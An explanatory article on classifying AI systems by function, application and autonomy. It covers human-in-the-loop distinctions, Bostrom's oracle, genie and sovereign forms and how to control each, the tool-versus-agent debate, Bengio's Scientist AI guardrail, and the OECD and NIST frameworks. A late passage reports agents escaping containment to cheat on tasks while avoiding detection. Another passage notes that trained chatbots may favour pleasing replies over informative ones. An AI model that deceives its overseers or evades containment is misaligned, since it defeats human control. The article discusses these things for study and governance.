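# Classifying AI systems by function, application and autonomy

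## Ways of sorting AI systems other than by capability

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input and works out how to turn it into an output, such as a prediction, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision. This summarizes the definition that the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, revised in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains the definition, which covers spam filters, chess programs, chatbots and driverless taxis. People who buy, regulate or study such different systems need some way to sort them. The most familiar way is by capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, regardless of what people use it for or how closely they watch it. Benchmarks and league tables measure capability. Other schemes sort systems by the work they do, the setting in which people use them, or how much they do without human involvement.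 Engineers have drawn up schemes of this last kind since the 1970s, and lawmakers now attach duties to some of the classes.

### What a capability ranking leaves open

League tables mostly rank models, but employers and hospitals use systems, which combine a model with instructions, data, software tools and permissions. The difference matters most for general-purpose models, which can serve many functions and applications. The standard example is the large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text and produces text in reply. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) lists some of the jobs that organisations give these models: checking contracts against company guidelines, reconciling suppliers' invoices, summarising the history of IT faults and screening job applicants. One model could do all four and also draft the office's letters without its league table position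 changing, but the consequences of its mistakes would differ. A clumsy letter wastes a minute of the reader's time, a bad screening decision can deprive someone of a job, and a model with control of the company's accounts can pay the wrong supplier overnight, before anyone notices.

Even performance depends on how a system is set up. Roy and two co-authors gave four language models 210 CVs for 14 job roles and asked for assessments in six formats. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail did, and when the models compared candidates with each other, the order of the CVs affected the result. The researchers therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and permissions, and not of the model alone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel,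 2025) makes a similar point about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, often many in a row, to pursue a goal. The same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on the environment and the tools its builders give it.

Capability still matters, because a system that reads CVs badly will screen applicants badly however closely people supervise it. But a buyer who knows only a system's capability rank does not know what it will do, whom it will affect, or who will supervise it.

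### Function, application and autonomy

Function is the kind of work a system does, such as recognising, forecasting, recommending or acting. Official definitions usually describe it by the system's output. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, cited in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), mentions content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions as outputs.

Application is the domain and purpose a system serves, such as hiring, driving or diagnosis. Intended use is the purpose the maker declares, and many laws classify systems by it. A system's application can differ from its intended use, since a customer may use the system for something its maker never mentioned.

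Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement, whereas agency is the range of actions open to it. The word "autonomy" is ambiguous because it can refer to what a system is built to do alone, what its owner permits it to do alone, or what it does alone in practice once people are used to it. These can differ for a single system, as with the sentry robots that South Korea installed along its northern border for testing in 2010. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the robots had an automatic mode in which they could make the decision to fire on their own, but they were not permitted to fire without a human command.

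Function, application and autonomy vary independently. A single function, such as ranking, can be applied to songs or job applicants. A single application, such as hiring, can involve several functions, with one program writing the advertisement and another scoring the CVs. Autonomy can differ even when function and application are the same. For example, software that prepares supplier payments may wait for a clerk to release them or may release them itself. Autonomy does not rise with capability either. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, on a ship in 1980. The Navy describes it as able to find, track and fire at targets and judge whether it has destroyed them, all on its own, but it can do nothing else. A current language model that drafts letters for someone to edit is far more capable by any general measure but has almost no autonomy.

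### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a system's autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch used much the same three categories for robotic weapons in 2012.

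*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest way to distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop". It replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop, and if the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop however routine signing off has become, while a supervisor who watches carefully and chooses not to step in is still on the loop.

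Ordinary usage is looser. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions that have since become mixed: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. Baum and Laux complain that the phrase now covers both an annotator whose labels a learning system repeatedly requests and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The definition in *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI, refers to a capability for human intervention in every decision. By that definition, a manager who could step in but need not is in the loop, whereas the gate-and-switch test puts the same manager on the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*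 that the phrase does not suit the decision systems that dominate today, and that using it indiscriminately makes those systems look safer than they are, much as greenwashing does for polluters.

Oversight is the ability of people to understand, correct or stop a system while it is in use, and a position in or on the loop does not guarantee it. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes oversight as actively assessing outputs and, where necessary, overriding, suspending or disregarding them. A clerk who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day without reading is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux say that a well-prepared person on the loop may offer better protection than such a clerk, which seems right, though it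 depends heavily on the person being well prepared. Mitchell and her co-authors describe how users of AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated approval requests.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for what a system does. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that in government this duty could fall on the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. Human oversight does not guarantee accountability. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns against adding a human merely to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology's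 reputation.

### Kinds of classification

A nominal scale sorts AI systems into kinds without ranking them, as when they are grouped by application into hiring, driving and diagnosis. An ordinal scale also ranks its classes from less to more, as most autonomy scales do. It does not fix the distances between classes, so level 4 does not mean twice as much autonomy as level 2.

Ranking can also hide a difference in kind. In one well-known set of automation levels, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the human's failure to respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

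AI systems can be sorted on one scale or along several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions for AI agents: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Such a profile keeps more information than a single number but is harder to write into a rule. To address this, *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) proposes that regulators measure systems continuously on decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, and attach requirements to thresholds that can move as evidence comes in. The proposal follows the example of credit scoring, where lenders adjust the cut-off with economic conditions. But thresholds still divide systems into categories when someone has to make a decision, just as lenders still refuse a borrower one point below the cut-off. Lenders also have an existing score to use, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel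 note that there is no standard way of measuring degrees of autonomy in AI agents.

Some classifications only describe AI systems, while others carry legal duties. UK data protection law requires extra safeguards when a decision has no meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, according to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Baum and Laux use "gate" and "switch" only to describe a person's position in a chain of causes. They deliberately treat as a separate question whether that person oversees the system effectively, which EU law requires for high-risk AI.

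How finely to divide AI systems depends on the purpose. Rystrøm and his co-authors suggest drawing a technical distinction only where two systems differ in their consequences for public values such as transparency and accountability. By that standard, a risk tier can be too coarse. It may group a predictive policing model with a hospital triage assistant, although the two differ in how well anyone can explain their outputs and in who is accountable for them. Specifying which of two similar statistical techniques a forecasting program uses is too fine, because an official would interpret its output the same way in either case. The standard suits public administration, but an engineer looking for faults would make different distinctions.

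### Three tests for a label

Whatever its form, a scheme is only as useful as the labels people get out of it. Three questions help to judge that.

One test of a classification scheme is whether two people would give the same system the same label. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for route choice, and effectively out of the loop for emergency braking. Two careful people could therefore disagree about how autonomous the car is, and each be right about part of it. To pass the test, a scheme must make clear which task the label refers to, and whether it concerns autonomy by design, by permission or in practice.

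A system labelled as human-supervised may get little effective supervision in use. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with an operator on the loop if the supervision is very limited. It quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who says the operator of an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells has half a second to overrule it and seldom wants to. More time does not always solve the problem, because even experts are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Managers can also weaken supervision, even when operators have no such bias. When Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three groups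 between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the authority to override it, but they were short of time and training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

The most direct evidence comes from hiring. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm summary DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). This shows that employers can be sincerely wrong about whether their own systems only support decisions. It doesn't show how common the mistake is across the economy, because the employers volunteered and the exercise was not an audit.

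Classifications also differ in whether they tell people what to do or who is responsible for harm. The British class does well here, since an employer whose decisions fall within it must put safeguards in place. It does less well on agreement, because two inspectors may differ over what makes human involvement "meaningful". The OECD's definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability to individual countries, which is reasonable for a definition but means that it doesn't establish anyone's duties. The label "fully autonomous weapon" is vivid but doesn't identify who is responsible. Human Rights Watch considers the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and finds each unsatisfactory as the party to hold responsible.

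### A hiring assistant

A single hypothetical example can be classified under each scheme that fits it. A company that fills a few dozen vacancies a year buys a hiring assistant from a software vendor. The assistant uses a general-purpose language model from another firm, to which the vendor has added instructions, a connection to the company's applicant database and access to an email account. For each vacancy, the assistant reads the CVs and covering letters, compares them with the job requirements, gives every candidate a score with a short reason, and ranks the candidates. It also writes each candidate an invitation or a rejection.

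The company can change a menu setting that controls how the assistant sends rejection letters. In *review* mode, no letter goes out until a recruiter approves it. In *delay* mode, the letters go out after 24 hours unless the recruiter stops them. In *direct* mode, the assistant sends them as soon as it has finished ranking the candidates. The model, the instructions and the ranking are identical in all three modes. If a good candidate is rejected by mistake, responsibility might fall on the model's developer, the vendor, the company or the recruiter.

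The company is imaginary, but products like this are on sale. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests that the campaign group ran on two recruitment platforms in January and February 2026. One of them, Talenteria, advertises that it uses ChatGPT to write job descriptions and emails to candidates, run its recruitment chatbot and do initial screening. The testers set up ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each under a different test name. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Nobody knows exactly how widespread such tools are. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. Privacy International applies the same estimate to automated or algorithmic systems of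 any kind, so the share using a language model may be much smaller.

In the imaginary company, the recruiter in review mode sees the ranked list with a score beside each name and, below the list, a button that approves all the letters at once. She can press it without opening any CVs.

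## Sorting by function: reactive machines, oracles, tools and agents

Schemes based on function sort systems by the work they do, which for the hiring assistant is the same in all three modes. Official bodies use lists of tasks. The schemes that students and AI safety writers know best are broader. They sort systems by how much of the past they take into account, how they choose an action, or whether they only answer questions or also act on the answers. The last distinction has caused the most argument, because some researchers hope that a very capable AI system would be safe if it only answered questions.

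### Hintze's four types

Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, divided AI into four types in an article for general readers, *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). A reactive machine (type I) responds only to the present situation. Hintze's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. It compared possible moves from the current position and, apart from a rule about repetition, ignored earlier moves. Hintze also classes Google's Go program AlphaGo as reactive. A limited-memory machine (type II) keeps observations for a short time. A self-driving car, for example, must watch another car for a few moments to work out its speed, but it doesn't build up experience from such observations as a human driver does.

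A type III machine would have a theory of mind, meaning it would understand that people have thoughts and feelings that affect what they do. A type IV machine would also represent itself, which Hintze equates with consciousness. He presented both as machines still to be built. The online course provider Coursera still teaches the four types and describes the last two as conceptual. However, it defines limited-memory (type II) machines as ones that learn from data, whereas Hintze defined them as machines that briefly keep track of what they have observed. AlphaGo learned from an enormous number of games, so it is type I by Hintze's account and type II by Coursera's.

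A current language model fits none of the four neatly. Within a conversation it works from the text so far, and it keeps nothing afterwards unless the product stores notes, which resembles limited memory. But it also draws on its training, which gives it far more experience than Hintze's cars had, though second-hand. It isn't a good example of a reactive machine either, because Hintze expected those to behave identically in the same situation, and Privacy International's testers got different scores for the same CV.

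Theory of mind is harder to judge. Psychologists test for it in children by asking what a character in a story wrongly believes, and language models can often answer correctly. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model represents the character's beliefs, as Hintze's definition requires, or has learned how such stories usually go. His fourth type, self-awareness, combines the ability to represent oneself with consciousness. A chatbot can correctly describe itself as a language model, but few people would accept that as evidence of consciousness.

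Hintze's types rank machines by how close they come to a human mind, so the scheme is more like a capability scale than a classification by function. A driverless car and a translation program could both be type II, and a buyer can't tell from the label what a system will do or who should supervise it. But Hintze wanted to show what AI research still lacked, and classes that no existing system belongs to are useful for that.

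### Russell and Norvig's five designs

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, sorts systems by how they choose what to do. By "agent" the textbook means anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat qualifies. A driverless taxi can illustrate all five designs:

- A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it senses now. If the car in front brakes, the taxi brakes.
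- A model-based agent also keeps track of what it can't currently see, such as a cyclist who has passed behind a lorry.
- A goal-based agent works out which actions will lead to a particular result, such as reaching the station.
- A utility-based agent compares how good different results would be, and so can trade a faster journey against a safer one.
- A learning agent improves with feedback. Engineers can add learning to any of the other four designs.

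Hintze's scheme and Russell and Norvig's classify Deep Blue very differently. Hintze puts it in his most basic class because it ignored the past. It ranks well above a simple reflex agent under Russell and Norvig's criteria because it looked many moves ahead and chose between the positions it might reach. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first is about memory and the second about planning.

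The textbook's scheme works best when engineers have written each part of a program and can point to the component that holds the goal. Developers instead build a language model by training a large network on text, and it takes research to find out whether the result contains anything like a goal or a model of the world. Two experts could agree that a language model came from a learning process and still disagree about which of the other designs it resembles.

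### Bostrom's oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was concerned with how to control machines far more intelligent than people. One chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares four forms, or "castes", that such machines might take. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarise most of the chapter. An unsigned summary, *From Superinelligence* [sic], lists which methods of control would work on each form.

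An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow example. People keep a good deal of control over an oracle, since they choose the questions and decide whether to act on the answers. They can "box" it (cut it off from the world except for a narrow channel), put the same question to several oracles, or ask for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Bostrom thought that even an oracle whose aims differed from its owner's could be useful. But an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner great power and little protection against using it foolishly.

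A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. It has to understand what its user means as well as what the user says. Boxing works only partly, because a genie needs access to the world to do its job. Bostrom suggests that anyone who wants to confine one tightly might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints. People can review a genie's work between commands, and its builders can add a preview that describes what it is about to do. Grace doubts that previews would catch the worst mistakes. A description of a complicated plan has to omit most of the details, and a genie that misunderstands its user's values won't know which ones the user would object to.

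A sovereign acts in the world by itself to pursue aims that may be long-range. Boxing doesn't apply, and the builders have to get its aims right the first time. One advantage over an oracle or a genie is that nobody can hijack it once it is running. Grace points out that even an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own would count as a sovereign.

A tool is a system that was not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom doubted that this would make it safe, because a very powerful tool would need powerful internal methods for searching through possible plans, and the search might produce agent-like behaviour that its builders had taken no precautions against.

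The first three forms differ mainly in how much they may do before a person can direct them again, while a tool differs in its internal design. The classes therefore overlap, and an oracle may be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering. Grace instead rates systems separately on how far they pursue goals and how much ongoing control people have. A tool can then run unsupervised, like the "autonomous tool" she imagines, which reads scientific papers and produces popular science books all day with nobody directing it and no goal of its own.

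Bostrom warned against relying too heavily on the labels, because each form could more or less imitate the others. If someone asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follows them faithfully, the result is much the same as if they had given a genie a command. He also thought it was not obvious how to rank the forms by safety, because the safety of an obedient system depends on who gives the orders.

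### The argument over tool AI

Bostrom was responding partly to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky published a criticism of the Singularity Institute (now called MIRI), a research group that worked on making superhuman AI "friendly". In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that the institute had assumed such an AI would be an agent.

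Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. Tricking the user would serve no purpose. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a fixed set of data, D. They differ in the second step. A tool shows a person the result, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever the two steps can be separated, which Karnofsky thought was true of most or all modern software. A general AI in tool mode could then be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

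Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool could take its data as given and recommend what else to collect. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of competitors. He answered that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly stop to apply a theory of friendliness. He may be right, but then the safety of tools depends on people choosing to keep them as tools.

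Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. He denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and high-frequency trading programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve. His more important point was that it is hard to specify safely how a tool should explain its plan. Deep Blue's reason for a move was an enormous tree of possible continuations, which no human could read through. So somebody has to write a program that selects what to tell the user by some standard. If the standard is how well the user understands, the program is choosing its words for their effect on someone's mind. If the standard is how good the outcome will be, a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

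This argument is weak when applied to Google Maps, which doesn't select wording by predicting how a driver will react. It is stronger for chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies. That training rewards replies that please the reader, which may not be the ones that inform the reader.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, and had seen the distinction between tools and agents as a strong candidate. He later concluded that they had no such reasons. That conclusion was more about the experts than the distinction, but his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives a technical reason for his change of mind. Reinforcement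 learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that they would prove infeasible.

The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and revised since. One of its two main arguments is economic. People want to reach their destination rather than just get good advice about the route. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If someone checking a trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the process. (In general, if the person takes a share *h* of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.) Human checking may also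 make results worse. Branwen describes chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, in which victories from about 2007 increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult. He offers a short proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when not to act, must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent that only communicates is a tool.

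The proof seems sound within its limits, but Branwen defines action broadly. By his definition, a network acts when it focuses on one corner of a photograph, though a supervisor would not need to approve that. The history of language models also only partly supports this argument, because they became broadly useful mainly by learning to predict text, before developers gave them many actions to take. Branwen draws a different lesson from this history. He had thought the risk of a tool starting to behave like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction.

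In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the assumption that general AI would be a single system, which both sides had shared while arguing about whether to let it act. He expected general ability to come from many separate services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a design. Such services could also automate AI research, with no single agent rewriting its own code. Drexler also distinguished learning a skill from exercising it, since a system can be highly competent at a task without continuing to learn while it works.

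General-purpose models have not followed this plan, since one model can do many unrelated jobs, but companies often sell such a model inside a narrow product, which is closer to what Drexler described. But if a program calls one service after another in pursuit of a goal and nobody reviews the steps, the combination is an agent even though none of the services is.

### Scientist AI

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has led an ambitious recent attempt to revive the idea of powerful AI that doesn't act. Karnofsky had expected software to be tool-like by default, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the leading companies are concentrating on agents. Under its proposal, engineers would have to design AI systems without agency and prevent them from acquiring it later.

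Bengio and his colleagues call their system a Scientist AI. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions, giving the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Both parts track their own uncertainty. Training rewards good explanations of the data, regardless of any effects the system might have on the world. They argue that this objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should make the system both safer and more accurate by bringing it closer to that solution.

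An answer can still influence events, as when a forecast of an election result changes how people vote. To avoid this, the proposal asks the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes its incentive to make its own predictions come true, but it can also make the forecasts less accurate, because people will read them in a world where the system does exist. For example, a forecast of a bank's prospects could be badly wrong if it ignores the effect of its own publication.

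Bengio and his colleagues want the system to help scientists do research and, eventually, build more intelligent AI safely. They also propose using it as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit. This partly answers Branwen's economic objection, because companies could keep using agents. But people would still have to choose the harms and the limits, and Bengio and his colleagues say it appears impossible to define wrong behaviour formally without listing every case.

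A guardrail also does more than answer questions. When its estimate automatically stops an action or lets it through, the guardrail makes a decision that a human in the loop would otherwise make. The design might make the guardrail more honest than the agent it checks, which would be valuable, but there would still be no human in the loop.

Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and Bengio has since built an organisation around it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 LawZero had published a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would judge and block other models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Canada and Germany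 have together promised up to 300 million dollars, according to a Chinese-language press release from PR Newswire. In November 2026 Be Giant reported that researchers were still building the system, so nobody yet knows whether it would remain non-agentic at the scale its designers intend.

### When a language model gets tools

The case for oracles and tools depends on the assumption that a system's function limits the harm it can do. Language models test that assumption in practice, because a model that answers questions can be turned into an agent with little engineering and no change to the model itself. The model only produces text. A surrounding program checks the text for a command in an agreed format, such as a request to search a database or send an email. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces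 a final answer or the process reaches a set limit.

An article in Quillette (2024) classes OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as one of Bostrom's oracles. It classes the custom versions that users could link to actions, released in November 2023, as genies. A similar system with a longer-running loop and a broader goal would begin to look like a sovereign.

Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. But this separation makes it as easy to add the acting step as to leave it out, and companies have had strong commercial reasons to add it. A label such as "oracle" therefore describes only a system's current configuration.

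Limits on function still help. A model without access to an email account can't send a rejection letter, however persuasive its reasoning. Bengio and his colleagues recommend similar restrictions for agents, including narrower knowledge, fewer possible actions and shorter planning. These restrictions limit agency in the sense of what a system can reach, and engineers can enforce many of them from outside the model. But the restrictions have to hold, and *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

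A system can also cause harm without acting itself. Google Maps only displays directions, but thousands of people follow them. Branwen notes that drivers who follow route-planning apps can make traffic worse for everyone, because each takes the route that looks best for their own car.

### The hiring assistant under Hintze and Bostrom

The hiring assistant best fits Type II in Hintze's scheme. It works from a set of documents for a while and can look up earlier applicants in the database, but it doesn't learn from the people the company hires. Hintze's self-driving cars are also Type II. The assistant gets the same label in review, delay and direct mode, so the label doesn't help a company choose among them.

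Bostrom's classes describe the assistant better. If it had no email account and only ranked the candidates, it would be an oracle. With the account, it is a genie because it carries out a command to deal with one vacancy and then waits for the next command. It would become a sovereign if the company told it to keep every team fully staffed and let it decide when to advertise and whom to reject. In review mode, the genie shows the recruiter a preview that she must approve. In delay mode, she has 24 hours to look at the preview, and in direct mode she doesn't get a preview.

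Karnofsky's distinction fits two of the three modes. In review mode the assistant is a tool that shows its results and leaves the decision to the recruiter, and in direct mode it is an agent that acts on the results itself. Delay mode fits neither description, because the assistant shows its results and then acts on them unless she objects. Even in review mode, calling the assistant a tool assumes that she considers the results, as a driver looks at the map before choosing a road. If she approves all the letters without opening a CV, the assistant's ranking determines who gets rejected, just as it would in direct mode.

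## The OECD framework and the NIST use taxonomy

A single label such as "oracle" or "type II" leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know about the hiring assistant. The obvious alternative is a form with many fields, such as the OECD's Framework for the Classification of AI Systems (2022), which covers function, application and autonomy. More than 60 experts worked on it, and they wrote it mainly for policymakers who need to describe a particular system in the setting where people use it.

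### Five dimensions

The form has 37 criteria, which the OECD groups into five dimensions:

- People and planet: who uses the system and how well trained they are, whom it affects, whether those people can opt out or challenge the output, and what it might do to human rights, well-being and jobs.
- Economic context: the industry, the business function, whether the operator seeks a profit, whether essential services depend on the system, and how widespread and mature it is.
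- Data and input: where the data come from, who or what collects them, whether they identify individuals, and whether they suit the purpose.
- AI model: whether people wrote its rules or it learned from data, whether it goes on changing in use, and how far users can understand its outputs.
- Task and output: what the system does, and how far it acts on the results.

Application falls mostly under the first two dimensions, while function and autonomy fall under the last. The OECD gives the example of a forecasting algorithm that might help with logistics or hiring. Its task would be the same in both, but the entries for business function and human rights would differ.

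### Tasks and action autonomy

The OECD lists seven tasks. *Recognition* puts data into categories, as when a program labels a photograph "cat". *Event detection* finds patterns and anomalies, such as a fraudulent payment. *Forecasting* uses past behaviour to predict outcomes. *Personalisation* builds a profile of an individual and adapts to it, as shopping recommendation systems do. *Interaction support* interprets and creates content for conversations, as chatbots and voice assistants do. *Goal-driven optimisation* looks for the best solution to a defined problem, such as winning a game. *Reasoning with knowledge structures* infers new outcomes through modelling and simulation.

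The OECD's list of seven tasks predates ChatGPT and does not include generating text or images, which the OECD treats as a composite of forecasting and recognition. It also warned that the categories would need regular review.

The OECD framework has four levels of autonomy, adapted from aviation research. With no action autonomy, the system can't act on its output, which a person can use or ignore. With low autonomy, the system acts if a person agrees; with medium autonomy, it acts unless a person vetoes; and with high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. The OECD equates low autonomy with a human in the loop, medium with a human on the loop, and high with a human out of the loop. This is consistent with Baum and Laux's test.

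The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can act without human involvement". Here "can" could refer to what the system is designed to be able to do or to what it is permitted to do. The hiring assistant is able to send letters without approval whatever its current setting, so under the design reading its autonomy is always high. Permission seems the better reading, since the form is meant for systems in a specific context. Neither reading covers how much a system actually does without human involvement.

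### How often people agreed

Several groups tested drafts of the framework. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), using four frameworks, including an early version of the OECD's. According to OECD notes (2021), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed more than 100 classifications around the same time.

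The trial closest to the published version took place in June 2021, when the OECD invited people from government, business, civil society and universities to classify one of seven systems online. These were a credit scorer, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, a shopping recommendation engine, a voice assistant, and programs that find icebergs in satellite images, predict drug interactions and rate the quality of face photographs. Over 850 people started the survey, but only 151 fully classified one of the seven systems. Of those, 51 chose or were given the recommendation engine and seven the iceberg finder. Another 18 people classified a system of their own choice.

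The OECD measured agreement by the share of respondents who gave the same answer about a system, averaged over the systems:

| Criterion | Possible answers | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether personal data identify people | 2 | 85% |
| Whether people can opt out | 2 | 78% |
| Tasks | 7 | 78% |
| Risks to human rights | 3 | 70% |
| Degree of human involvement | 3 | 58% |
| Level of autonomy | 3 | 56% |
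| How developers built the model | 3 | 56% |
| Quality of the data | 3 | 52% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. If a question has two answers, at least half the respondents will always choose the same one, while with three answers the minimum is a third. The figure for tasks may also overstate agreement, because a system can have several tasks and the OECD averaged agreement over the separate answers when a criterion had more than one question. Even so, 56% agreement on autonomy is poor.

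Agreement on autonomy was high only for AlphaGo Zero. For the credit scorer, the system most like the hiring assistant, no more than half the respondents chose the same level. The OECD's short description includes the system's role in judging a loan applicant's creditworthiness, but not whether a bank employee makes the final decision. The respondents may therefore have chosen different levels because they made different guesses about how the bank uses the system, rather than because they disagreed about the scale.

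Respondents agreed more about effects and economic context than about technical matters, which many left blank or marked as uncertain. They also agreed more about specific applications than about general ones such as the voice assistant. In response, the OECD marked 13 criteria, including data quality but not autonomy, to be completed only "where objective and consistent information is available". The published form also uses the single four-level scale in place of the survey's two three-answer questions on autonomy and human involvement. The 56% is therefore evidence that people find autonomy hard to judge, but it doesn't test the scale that the OECD adopted.

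Experts also had trouble when the OECD's own network classified four systems, including the credit scorer and GPT-3. The network listed the credit scorer's application area as "human language technologies", although the system works from rules and payment histories. It also answered "Yes" to the question of whether the system consists of one model or several, which leaves the question unresolved.

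### NIST's sixteen activities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published a much shorter scheme. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024, NIST AI 200-1) starts from what a person is trying to achieve and classifies the ways an AI system can contribute. It lists 16 activities: content creation, content synthesis, decision making, detection, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, monitoring, performance improvement, personalization, prediction, process automation, recommendation, robotic automation and vehicular automation.

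A task consists of one or more activities. The activities are meant to be independent of technique and domain, so sales and weather forecasts both count as prediction, whether the program uses a neural network or something simpler. The aim is to improve evaluation. Working out how to test a system that monitors wildfires may help in testing one that monitors factory equipment, whereas a recommendation system would need different measures.

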